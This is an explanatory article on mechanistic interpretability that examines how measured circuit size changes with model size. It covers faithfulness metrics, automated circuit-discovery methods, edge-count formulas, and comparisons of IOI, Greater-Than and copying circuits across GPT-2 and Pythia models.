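# How discovered circuit size changes as language models get larger

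## What is a circuit, and how is its size measured?

A circuit is a small part of a language model's computation that can by itself reproduce the model's behaviour on one narrow task. Circuits are central to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer a neural network's computation into steps a person can follow. Many of the detailed circuit studies are of GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that OpenAI released in 2019. The most capable models are several orders of magnitude larger. As a model grows, the circuit for a fixed task might stay the same size, gain parts or become scattered across many parts. Which of these happens affects how far findings from small models apply to large ones, and how much work it would take to explain a large model.

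### The model as a graph

A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for coming next. A standard function then turns the logits into probabilities. Almost all current language models are transformers, which Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe as a stack of layers that refine one vector per token. Each layer adds to the vector rather than overwriting it:

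h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + f_l

In this equation, h_l is the vector after layer l, a_l is what the layer's attention heads contribute, and f_l is what its MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) contributes. The running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads are the only parts that move information between tokens. For example, a head at the end of a sentence can attend to a name near the beginning and copy it forward. An MLP layer works on each token position separately and transforms the information already there. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

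Each layer adds its output to a running total, so the input to any part of the model is the sum of the outputs of all earlier parts. This lets researchers draw the model as a computational graph. The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the final logits, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that can take its output as input. Some studies use finer nodes, such as learned features (directions in the model's internal activity that stand for something a person can name). A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the logits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines it as the minimal subgraph whose behaviour on the task matches the whole model's. Researchers aim for a minimal circuit but can't guarantee one, because the paper's graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, too many to test every subset.

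### Ablation and faithfulness

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". To study how it does so, researchers pair this clean prompt with a corrupted one that differs in a crucial detail. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses the corrupted prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John".

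The test of a proposed circuit then takes two runs. The first run feeds the model the corrupted prompt and records the output of every node. The second feeds it the clean prompt, but on every edge outside the circuit it substitutes the recorded corrupted value for the current one. Formally, the input to a node v becomes

Σ [ i_e · z_u + (1 − i_e) · z′_u ]

where the sum runs over all edges e from earlier nodes u to v, z_u is the output of u in the current run, z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and i_e is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With every edge in the circuit, this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt. With none, it is equivalent to the model on the corrupted prompt. If the circuit still favours "Mary" while the rest of the model carries information that points to "John", the circuit does the work.

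This substitution is one form of ablation, which means replacing a part's output with something uninformative. Other forms use zero or an average. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) replaced outputs with their average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, after finding that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant. The choice of replacement affects which parts end up in the circuit. Any part that behaves identically on the clean and corrupted prompts, such as one that only registers that some name should come next, can be ablated without affecting the result, so it is left out of the circuit.

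Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. For IOI the usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Hanna and colleagues put such measures on a common scale with the formula (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's score, b is the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ is its score on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on clean prompts, and a value of 0 means it does no better than the full model on corrupted ones.

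The alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole distribution over next tokens:

D_KL = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

Here p is the full model's probability for token y and q is the circuit's. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer KL divergence because a circuit's logit difference can exceed the model's. In one of their early runs, the candidate subgraphs' logit differences ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. KL divergence is also stricter, since it accounts for changes in the probability of words other than the two names.

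### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, starting at the logits and working backwards to the heads that influenced them. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which fall into seven classes according to their function. In their account, the circuit carries out a short algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

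| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that information to detect the repeat by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
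| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 over many IOI sentences. The 26 heads alone come within 0.46 of that, or 87% of the full model's performance. These tests kept all the MLP layers in place, so the count of 26 doesn't include everything the task requires.

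A circuit's size also depends on the criterion it has to meet. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that had no backup or negative heads and only two heads each from the induction and duplicate token classes. The simpler circuit had 13 heads and was at least as faithful, missing the model's logit difference by only 0.1. The larger circuit includes the extra heads to meet a different criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to keep behaving alike when the same heads are ablated in both. The simpler circuit failed this test easily. The 26-head circuit passed when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But a targeted search found sets whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference, so even this circuit, the most closely studied in the field, is incomplete.

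### Three ways to find a circuit automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so comparisons across many models depend on automatic methods. Three of these methods appear repeatedly in research on circuit size. Each starts from a computational graph and a set of clean and corrupted prompts.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), a method from Conmy and colleagues, works through the graph from the output back to the input and tests removing one edge at a time. It permanently removes an edge if doing so raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold τ, and otherwise keeps it.

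EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), from Hanna and colleagues, estimates the effect of ablating each edge individually, for all edges at once. An edge's score is the change in its activation between the clean and corrupted prompts, multiplied by a gradient that measures how sensitive the model's performance is to that change. The method averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts because the gradient at any single point may be close to zero. The circuit consists of the edges with the largest absolute scores.

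*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced Edge Pruning, which gives each edge an adjustable mask between 0 and 1 that mixes its clean and corrupted activations. Gradient descent tunes all the masks together to keep the KL divergence low, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, the method sets each mask to 1 or 0, and the edges at 1 form the circuit.

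The methods differ in how much computation they need and in what determines the size of the circuit. ACDC needs at least one test per edge, and Bhaskar and colleagues judge it unworkable for models with billions of parameters, whereas the number of passes in EAP-IG does not depend on model size. In ACDC, circuit size depends on the threshold for a single edge. In Edge Pruning, the researcher largely sets the size by choosing a target sparsity in advance, then measures faithfulness. Tigges and colleagues instead use EAP-IG to search for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance. This last rule is the most natural for comparing models, since it holds faithfulness roughly constant and lets size vary.

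The choice of performance metric also affects which heads are included. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC optimise the logit difference on IOI, it missed the negative name mover heads at every threshold. With KL divergence it found them, but only at low thresholds that also included many heads that were not in the circuit found by hand.

### Families of models

To isolate the effect of model size, a researcher needs models that differ in little else. Two models from different developers may have been trained on different text, so a difference between their circuits could come from the text rather than the size. Developers often release families of models that share a design but differ in size, and comparing models within a family avoids much of this problem.

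The GPT-2 family has four models, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family created for research of this kind, with eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Every Pythia model in a set was trained on the same data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens in batches of equal size. The developers also released 154 snapshots of each model taken during training, so researchers can compare two sizes after the same amount of text. The smallest model has 6 layers of 8 heads, and the largest has 36 layers of 40. The control is good but not perfect, because depth and width do not grow in a fixed proportion and the learning rate, which sets how large a step each training update takes, falls from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the largest.

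### Four quantities that go by the name of size

A circuit's absolute size can be measured in nodes or edges. The number of nodes is the simplest measure, and the IOI circuit has 26, counting only heads. The number of edges can be very different. Conmy and colleagues described the same circuit as a set of connections, included the MLP layers, and split each head into its query (what the head looks for), key (what each token is matched on) and value (what the head copies). Their version has 1,041 edges.

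Fractional size is the absolute size divided by the number of nodes or edges in the whole computational graph. The 26 heads are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, and the 1,041 edges are about 3.2% of the 32,923 edges in Conmy and colleagues' graph. Wang and colleagues count each head separately at each token position, which makes their circuit 1.1% of the total. These three percentages describe the same circuit in the same model, so a percentage means little without its denominator. The edge total also depends partly on convention. Conmy and colleagues' graph has 432 more edges than Hanna and colleagues' graph, exactly three per head, which fits the three internal links it includes from each head's query, key and value to the head's output.

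The fourth quantity is the number of parts that must be ablated to destroy the behaviour. This count identifies bottlenecks, whereas circuit size includes every part that contributes. If ablating a few parts is enough, the behaviour is concentrated, even if the circuit is large. When the IOI circuit is run alone, ablating its four S-inhibition heads reduces the logit difference from about 3.1 to 0.24. In the full model, ablating just the first MLP layer reverses the sign of the logit difference, but ablating all three name movers reduces the difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensate.

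### Three possible answers

As a model grows, its circuit for a given task could include more heads or edges. The circuit could also take up a smaller share of the model. Or it could fragment, with several redundant parts each able to do what a single part did before, so that no one of them matters much.

These outcomes can occur together. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 edges in a graph of 30,000, and its counterpart in a larger model has 4,000 edges in a graph of a million. The number of edges in the circuit has quadrupled, while their share of the graph has fallen from 3.3% to 0.4%. If most of the additional edges duplicate work that the original 1,000 could do alone, the circuit has also fragmented.

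Fragmentation is the hardest of the three to detect from a circuit's size. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can produce the answer. Each is perfectly faithful on its own, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit can return only one, which is half of what the model uses. A larger model with ten such copies could yield a circuit no bigger than the one found in a smaller model with a single copy.

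## Why can a circuit grow in number while shrinking as a fraction?

A circuit's fractional size is its number of edges divided by the number of edges in the model's whole computational graph. That total grows much faster than the number of attention heads and MLP layers, because each of them can connect to every one in the layers before it. A larger model's circuit can therefore have more edges than a smaller model's and still take up a smaller share of its graph.

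### Counting the edges

Take a model with L layers, each with H attention heads and one MLP layer. A head in the first layer can read only the input, so it has one possible source. A head in the second layer can read the input and the H + 1 parts of the first layer, and each further layer adds another H + 1 sources. Taking one head from each layer, the sources add up to

S = L + (H + 1) · L(L − 1)/2

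A head has k edges per source, where k is 1 if researchers give it a single input and 3 if they separate its query, key and value. All the heads together therefore have kH · S incoming edges. The MLP layers have S, one per source. The logits read the input and all L(H + 1) heads and MLP layers. The total is

E = (kH + 1) · S + 1 + L(H + 1)

In GPT-2 and Llama models, each MLP also takes input from the heads in its own layer, which adds LH edges. Pythia models run each layer's heads and MLP in parallel, so they lack these edges.

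Pythia-70m has 6 layers of 8 heads, so S = 6 + 9 · 15 = 141 and, with k = 1, E = 9 · 141 + 1 + 54 = 1,324. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same number, and the formula also matches its counts for four larger Pythia models. With k = 3 and the extra LH edges, the formula gives the 32,491 edges that Hanna and colleagues report for GPT-2 small.

CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters, has 40 layers of 40 heads each. Its S is 32,020, so with k = 3 and the extra edges it has 3,877,661 edges in total. Bhaskar and colleagues list 3,872,820, which is 4,841 fewer. Their figure most likely leaves out the input's outgoing edges, which number exactly 4,841: three to each of the 1,600 heads, one to each of the 40 MLP layers and one to the logits.

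The table lists the published totals. The last column is calculated from them and shows what share of each graph a circuit of exactly 1,000 edges would be.

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Inputs per head (k) | Edges in the graph | Share taken by 1,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 × 8 | 1 | 1,324 | 76% |
| Pythia-160m | 12 × 12 | 1 | 11,467 | 8.7% |
| Pythia-410m | 24 × 16 | 1 | 80,581 | 1.2% |
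| Pythia-1b | 16 × 8 | 1 | 10,009 | 10% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 24 × 16 | 1 | 80,581 | 1.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | 3 | 32,491 | 3.1% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 40 × 40 | 3 | 3,872,820 | 0.026% |

### Edges grow with the square of the heads

When L and H are large, the number of edges is roughly k/2 · (LH)², or k/2 times the square of the total number of heads. Pythia-410m has 8 times as many heads as Pythia-70m and 61 times as many edges. By the same formula, the largest Pythia model, with 36 layers of 40 heads, has 1,061,983 edges. That is about 800 times as many as Pythia-70m, with 30 times as many heads and about 170 times as many parameters.

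Parameters can also grow without adding edges. A model's size depends partly on its width, the length of the vector in the residual stream, but width does not appear in the formula for the number of edges. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b both have 24 layers of 16 heads, so their graphs are identical, although the second model is twice as wide. Pythia-1b is wider than Pythia-410m but has fewer layers and heads, so it has more than twice the parameters but only an eighth of the edges. A circuit fixed at 1,000 edges would therefore make up 8.7% of the edges in Pythia-160m, 1.2% in Pythia-410m, 10% in Pythia-1b and 1.2% in Pythia-1.4b.

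Circuits with the same number of edges don't necessarily do the same amount of computation. Each edge in Pythia-1.4b carries a vector of 2,048 numbers, compared with 1,024 in Pythia-410m, so one edge in the wider model may do work that takes several edges in the narrower one.

### What a falling fraction shows

In the table, the mechanism stays the same, yet its share falls from 76% to 0.026%, so a falling fraction is not evidence that a larger model uses a simpler mechanism. The fraction can fall even when the mechanism grows. If the number of edges in the circuit grew in proportion to the number of heads, the 1,000 edges in Pythia-70m would become 8,000 in Pythia-410m, but their share would drop from 76% to 9.9%. A circuit's share stays constant only if the circuit grows as fast as the graph, whose edge count increases roughly with the square of the number of heads.

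Part of the percentage drop in the table comes from how researchers draw the graph. The Pythia totals use one input per head, while the CodeLlama total uses three. With one input per head, CodeLlama-13B would have about 1.32 million edges, and a 1,000-edge circuit would be 0.076% of them instead of 0.026%. The number of edges in the circuit could also change, since splitting a head's input may turn one connection into as many as three.

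Finer graphs have a larger effect. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every part of the model a separate node at each token position. On IOI prompts, this raises the total for GPT-2 small from 32,491 edges to an average of about 593,000, and the total for Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, is 25.7 million. The total also depends on the prompts. A version of the task that introduces the two names in the opposite order averages about 585,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

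If a faithful circuit is a tiny fraction of the graph, the behaviour survives the corruption of nearly the whole model, which is good evidence that the task depends on a small part of it. But the work of explaining the circuit depends on its absolute size. Bhaskar and colleagues note that even very sparse circuits in large models can have hundreds of edges and remain hard to interpret.

### How the stopping rule sets the size

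The number of edges in the circuit also depends on the rule a discovery method uses to decide which edges to include. Every method needs such a rule because edges range from crucial to nearly irrelevant, with no obvious gap between them.

One option is to require the circuit to keep a fixed share of the model's performance, such as the 80% that Tigges and colleagues use. Their search doesn't treat all models quite the same, because its initial range runs from one edge to 5% of the model's edges. With one input per head, 5% is 66 edges in Pythia-70m and 4,029 in Pythia-410m. If the search never went beyond this range, it could return much larger circuits in larger models partly because the upper limit was higher.

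An 80% target can also leave different amounts unexplained. If one model favours the right name by 2 logits and another by 5, a circuit that keeps 80% of that margin falls short by 0.4 logits in the first and 1.0 in the second.

ACDC instead applies its threshold τ to the effect of each edge. Conmy and colleagues used it to reduce GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges to 68 on Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The threshold limits the damage from each removal but sets no fixed limit on the total, which can grow in a larger graph because there are more edges to remove. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a τ of 0.00158 for Pythia-70m and 0.00063 for Pythia-1.4b. If each removal had increased the divergence by just under τ, the total would have been about 1.4 in the smaller model and about 50 in the larger. The actual divergences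 were far lower, at 0.24 and 0.50, but the fit was still looser in the larger model.

Each model had its own threshold, chosen by trying 11 values and weighing circuit size against divergence. The task was to recognise a repeated run of words and produce the word that had followed it the first time. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have identical graphs, so their fractions can differ only if their circuits have different numbers of edges. The circuit used to set the threshold had about 40% fewer edges in Pythia-1.4b. But the threshold for that model was also one step higher, and the circuit's divergence was 0.50, compared with 0.29 in Pythia-410m. Moving the threshold by one step changes the size of these circuits by a factor of two to three, so the choice of threshold could alone explain the difference.

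The third rule is a target sparsity, which Edge Pruning builds into its objective as a penalty:

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Here s is the share of edges removed, t is the target, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the method adjusts during the run to enforce the target. Bhaskar and colleagues raise t steadily from zero and find that s usually ends slightly below it, so the final edge count is close to what the researcher chose. The method's circuits in CodeLlama-13B each have less than 0.04% of the edges. They show that so few edges can be enough, but their size does not measure how many edges the model uses.

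Applying a single sparsity target to several models would keep the same fraction of edges in each. A target of 99%, for example, would keep 13 edges in Pythia-70m and 806 in Pythia-410m, whatever the task required. Circuits of the same size can also differ in quality. When Bhaskar and colleagues compared methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, using 200 examples and removing about 96.6% of edges, ACDC's circuit had a divergence of 0.92 and Edge Pruning's had 0.25.

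### Comparing whole curves

Comparing circuit sizes at a single faithfulness threshold can mislead. Suppose a small model's circuit needs 300 edges to reach 80% faithfulness and 3,000 to reach 95%, while a large model's needs 600 and 1,500. The large model's circuit is then twice the size of the small model's at 80% but half the size at 95%. Only the full curve of faithfulness against circuit size shows why the two comparisons differ.

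Researchers already draw such curves within one model. Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness in GPT-2 small at sizes from 30 to 1,000 edges, and went up to 2,000 when no smaller circuit was faithful. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, turned the curve into a score so that the choice of threshold would not affect comparisons between discovery methods. Each method has to produce circuits at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. From each circuit's faithfulness f, on a scale where the full model scores 1, the benchmark estimates two areas:

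CPR = ∫ f(x) dx

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(x)| dx

Both integrals run over x, the share of edges in the circuit, from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when a method finds parts that help the model do the task. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is lower when the circuit behaves more like the model, and 0 is best. A circuit that left out IOI's negative name mover heads might favour the right name more strongly than the full model does. This would push f above 1, which would raise CPR but make CMD worse.

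Other researchers have adopted the scores, including the organisers of a 2025 circuit discovery competition (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalise a method for correctly ranking a strongly negative part near the top, because the method will then include that part in small circuits, which lowers their faithfulness.

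MIB also needs a common unit of size because some methods select edges and others select whole nodes or parts of nodes. Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges, and a fraction of a node's output dimensions as the same fraction of those edges. With one input per head, an attention head in the first layer counts as 46 edges in Pythia-70m and 392 in Pythia-410m, but its share of the graph falls from 3.5% to 0.5%. A circuit consisting of just that head therefore has more edges in the larger model but makes up a smaller fraction of the graph.

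On IOI in MIB, EAP-IG has a CMD of 0.03 in GPT-2 small, 0.02 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, 0.04 in Gemma-2 2B and 0.01 in Llama-3.1 8B, while random circuits score around 0.7. These scores can't settle whether circuit size changes with model size. CMD is an area measured over the fraction of edges in the circuit, and the same fraction means more edges in a larger model. The area also gives very little weight to small circuits. If faithfulness jumped from 0 to 1 at 0.1% of the edges in one model and at 1% in another, the exact CMD values would be 0.001 and 0.01, so a tenfold difference in fractional size would barely show in a score rounded to two decimal places.

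Mueller and colleagues designed the scores to compare discovery methods, and a shared fractional axis works well for that. To compare models, a researcher could plot the same curves against the number of edges on a logarithmic scale, keeping the type of graph, the kind of corrupted prompts and the measure of faithfulness the same. If the larger model needed more edges at every level of faithfulness, its circuit would be larger in absolute terms whatever faithfulness threshold the researcher chose.

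## Does the same task use a larger circuit in bigger models of one family?

Researchers have compared circuits for the same task across model sizes within the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The evidence on whether larger models use the same kinds of attention heads is fairly consistent across both families. Larger models seem to use more heads, though some of that increase could come from how the studies counted them.

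### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium

GPT-2 medium has 384 attention heads (24 layers of 16), compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) traced GPT-2 medium's IOI circuit with path patching, as Wang and colleagues had done for GPT-2 small. Path patching replaces one head's output with its output on a different prompt, and passes that change only to a chosen later part of the model. If the logit difference falls, the connection between the head and that part matters for the task.

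Merullo and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. They first changed each head so that the change directly affected only the logits, which identified the heads that copy the name. They then looked for the heads that control where these copying heads attend, and for the heads that supply information to those controlling heads. GPT-2 medium favoured the right name in all 1,000 IOI sentences tested. It used the same types of head in the same order as GPT-2 small, from duplicate token and induction heads through inhibition heads to mover heads.

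The number of heads in each class differs. Merullo and colleagues list six mover heads, while GPT-2 small has three name movers. They found so many mover heads that they ran the next stage with several different subsets. They also identified three inhibition heads and one negative mover head, compared with four and two in GPT-2 small. The additional mover heads could mean that copying has spread over more heads. But GPT-2 small also has eight backup heads that copy once the name movers are ablated, so part of the difference may be in which heads are active before any ablation.

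In GPT-2 small, the two negative mover heads lower the logit of the right name. In GPT-2 medium, the single negative mover head (layer 19, head 1) attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the logit of the wrong name, contributing more to the logit difference than any other head. A mostly separate set of heads controls where it attends, so it can attend to the wrong name while the mover heads attend to the right one. Merullo and colleagues suggest that this separation may develop as models get larger.

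Evidence from Pythia makes that explanation less likely. Tigges and colleagues found heads with the same helpful effect in the Pythia models, including Pythia-160m, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small. These heads, which they call copy suppression heads, make the model less likely to predict the name that has appeared most often. In Pythia-160m, they too work without the signal from the inhibition heads. The difference between the two GPT-2 models may therefore be due more to the details of training than to size.

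The size of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium is harder to determine. Merullo and colleagues' results give 29 heads, 25 shared with the circuit for a second task and four used only for IOI. This count is not comparable with the 26 heads Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, because it mostly reflects the cut-off Merullo and colleagues chose. They kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of the tracing, whatever the task required, which is about eight heads per stage in GPT-2 medium and would be about three in GPT-2 small.

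The second task, Colored Objects, gave a stronger test of whether the heads do the same job in the larger model. The prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answers with one of the three colours but chooses the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads are active, but they spread their signal over all three colours. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as the account of IOI predicts. That account came from GPT-2 small, so it was good enough to guide a repair in a model nearly three times the size.

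They also suggest, but did not test, that deeper models might do better on such tasks because those models have several redundant sets of inhibition heads. This would be a case of fragmentation.

Greater-Than also works similarly in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The circuit that Merullo and colleagues traced in GPT-2 medium has 18 parts: nine attention heads and nine MLP layers. Most of the heads bring the digits of the starting year to the end of the sentence, and the MLP layers do most of the numerical comparison. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien described the same roles for the heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small.

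### The same steps across the Pythia family

Tigges and colleagues made the broadest comparison within one family. They measured performance on four tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and searched for circuits in the six models up to 2.8 billion, at each of the 154 training checkpoints. They did not search Pythia-6.9b and Pythia-12b because of the compute required.

| Task | Prompt and right answer | What changes in the corrupted prompt | Examples | Measure |
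|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" → "Mary" | "Mary" gives the drink | 70 | Logit difference |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" → "he" | A name of the opposite gender | 70 | Logit difference |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" → 33 or later | The starting year ends in 01 | 200 | Probability difference |
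| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | "The key" | 200 | Probability difference |

The probability difference is the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. It suits tasks with several right answers, such as Greater-Than, where many years can be correct.

These tasks are easy enough for small models that, by the end of training, every model except Pythia-70m performed about equally well on each of them. Pythia-70m never learns IOI. Similar performance makes circuit sizes easier to compare, because a circuit that keeps 80% of its model's performance has to meet a similar standard in each model.

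To find out whether the larger models solve IOI in the same way, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the circuit in Pythia-160m by hand. They then tested three steps in each model from Pythia-160m to Pythia-2.8b:

1. Name mover and copy suppression heads act directly on the logits.
2. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers.
3. Induction and duplicate token heads inform the S-inhibition heads.

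For each step, they calculated the share of the total effect that came from heads of the expected kind. In the second step, for example, they divided the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers by the effect of all the heads that could influence the name movers. To count as a name mover or copy suppression head, a head had to score above 10% on a test of its function. The name mover test measures how often the name a head attends to is among the five highest-scoring tokens in that head's output.

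The shares were generally above 50% in every model, and above 70% for the first step. They stayed roughly level during training once the circuit had formed. Unlike the larger models' circuits, the circuit in Pythia-160m, the smallest model tested, has no duplicate token heads, so it has to detect the repeated name through its induction heads.

These results support the view that all the models follow the same broad procedure, but they provide little information about circuit size because each score is a share. Two name movers that together produce 70% of the effect get the same score as ten that do. When the share is 50%, heads outside the known classes produce the other half of the step's effect, and the number of those heads could grow with the model.

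Individual heads can change while the procedure stays the same. In Pythia-160m, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head, which makes the model more likely to predict the next item in a sequence (such as "12" after "11"), lost that function while a head in the last layer gained it. The model's performance stayed steady during these changes. Tigges and colleagues also measured how much each circuit's nodes overlapped with those at earlier checkpoints. The overlap was generally higher and steadier in larger models, though the circuit for gendered pronouns could still change considerably late in training.

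### Larger Pythia models have circuits with more nodes

Tigges and colleagues counted the heads and MLP layers in each circuit, averaged the counts over all of a model's checkpoints, and correlated the averages with model size. The correlation was 0.9 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. On IOI, the circuits in Pythia-70m had the fewest nodes and those in Pythia-2.8b the most.

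All four correlations are positive, but each is based on at most six models. With six data points, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only the one for Greater-Than does. Chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.72 or stronger about 11% of the time, and one of 0.6 or stronger about 21% of the time. The four results also aren't independent, because they come from the same six models.

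A further problem for IOI is that the smallest model, Pythia-70m, doesn't learn the task, so the search looks for a circuit that keeps 80% of near-zero performance. The model's low node count sets the bottom of the trend but doesn't measure the size of a working mechanism. Excluding Pythia-70m would leave five models, and the correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant.

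Averaging over checkpoints is a smaller problem. Tigges and colleagues caution that circuits from early checkpoints, before a model can do the task, generally mean little. Name movers appear after 2 to 8 billion tokens, and only about 14 of the 154 checkpoints come before 8 billion. For a model that learns IOI on this schedule, such circuits make up about 9% of the average. However, the average hides how much some circuits changed in size. Some fluctuated widely during training while others stayed about the same size, with no clear pattern by model or task.

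Larger models also tend to have more nodes that a circuit could include. Counting heads and MLP layers, the six models have 54, 156, 408, 144, 408 and 1,056 nodes, in order of parameter count. These totals correlate at 0.90 with the models' nominal sizes. A circuit that took up the same fraction of the nodes in every model would therefore also give a correlation of 0.90, which equals the strongest that Tigges and colleagues found. A correlation also doesn't measure how fast the circuit grows, so a rise from 40 nodes to 50 could give the same value as a rise from 40 to 500.

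The search method could contribute to the growth in circuit size. Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG, which Bayat Makou and colleagues found to work poorly on their copying task in larger Pythia models. In models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the highest-scoring edges may not connect into a working circuit. If EAP-IG ranks edges less well in larger models, it has to include more of them to reach 80% of the model's performance, so the node count would rise even if the mechanism stayed the same. This problem may be milder on IOI, which compares only two names, whereas copying counts as correct only if the right word scores above the rest of the vocabulary.

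Tigges and colleagues interpret the higher counts as a diffusion of roles, with more heads performing the same function in a larger model. The six mover heads in GPT-2 medium fit this interpretation. But the total node count can't confirm it, because the extra nodes might perform new functions, like the duplicate token heads that the larger Pythia models have and Pythia-160m lacks. A direct test would count the heads of each class at each model size and check whether the new ones can replace the old ones.

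Comparing Pythia-1b with Pythia-410m can help separate the effect of parameter count on circuit size from the effect of the number of available nodes. Pythia-1b has more than twice as many parameters but only about a third as many nodes. Its circuit should be larger than Pythia-410m's if circuit size grows with parameter count, and smaller if it grows with the number of available nodes.

### Counting edges on a copying task

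Bayat Makou and colleagues report figures for both models. Their task, Literal Sequence Copying, gives the model five unrelated words followed by a target word, then ten distractor words, then the first five words again. The model has to produce the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the second appearance of the five words with random words, which removes the repetition.

They used ACDC to find 15 circuits in each of five models, varying how common the words were and repeating the extraction with new examples. They used one circuit per model to set ACDC's threshold τ. The paper gives circuit size as a share of the graph, which the table converts to an approximate number of edges.

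| Model | Edges in the graph | Threshold τ | Share kept | Edges kept | Average edges, 15 circuits | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 32.9% | 436 | 409 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 12.2% | 1,399 | 1,410 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 4.3% | 3,465 | 3,546 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 9.4% | 941 | 911 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2.6% | 2,095 | 2,256 | 0.50 |

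The share and number of edges kept, and the divergence, are those of the circuit that set the threshold. The averages across all 15 circuits are close to these values, so the differences between models don't depend on one unusual extraction.

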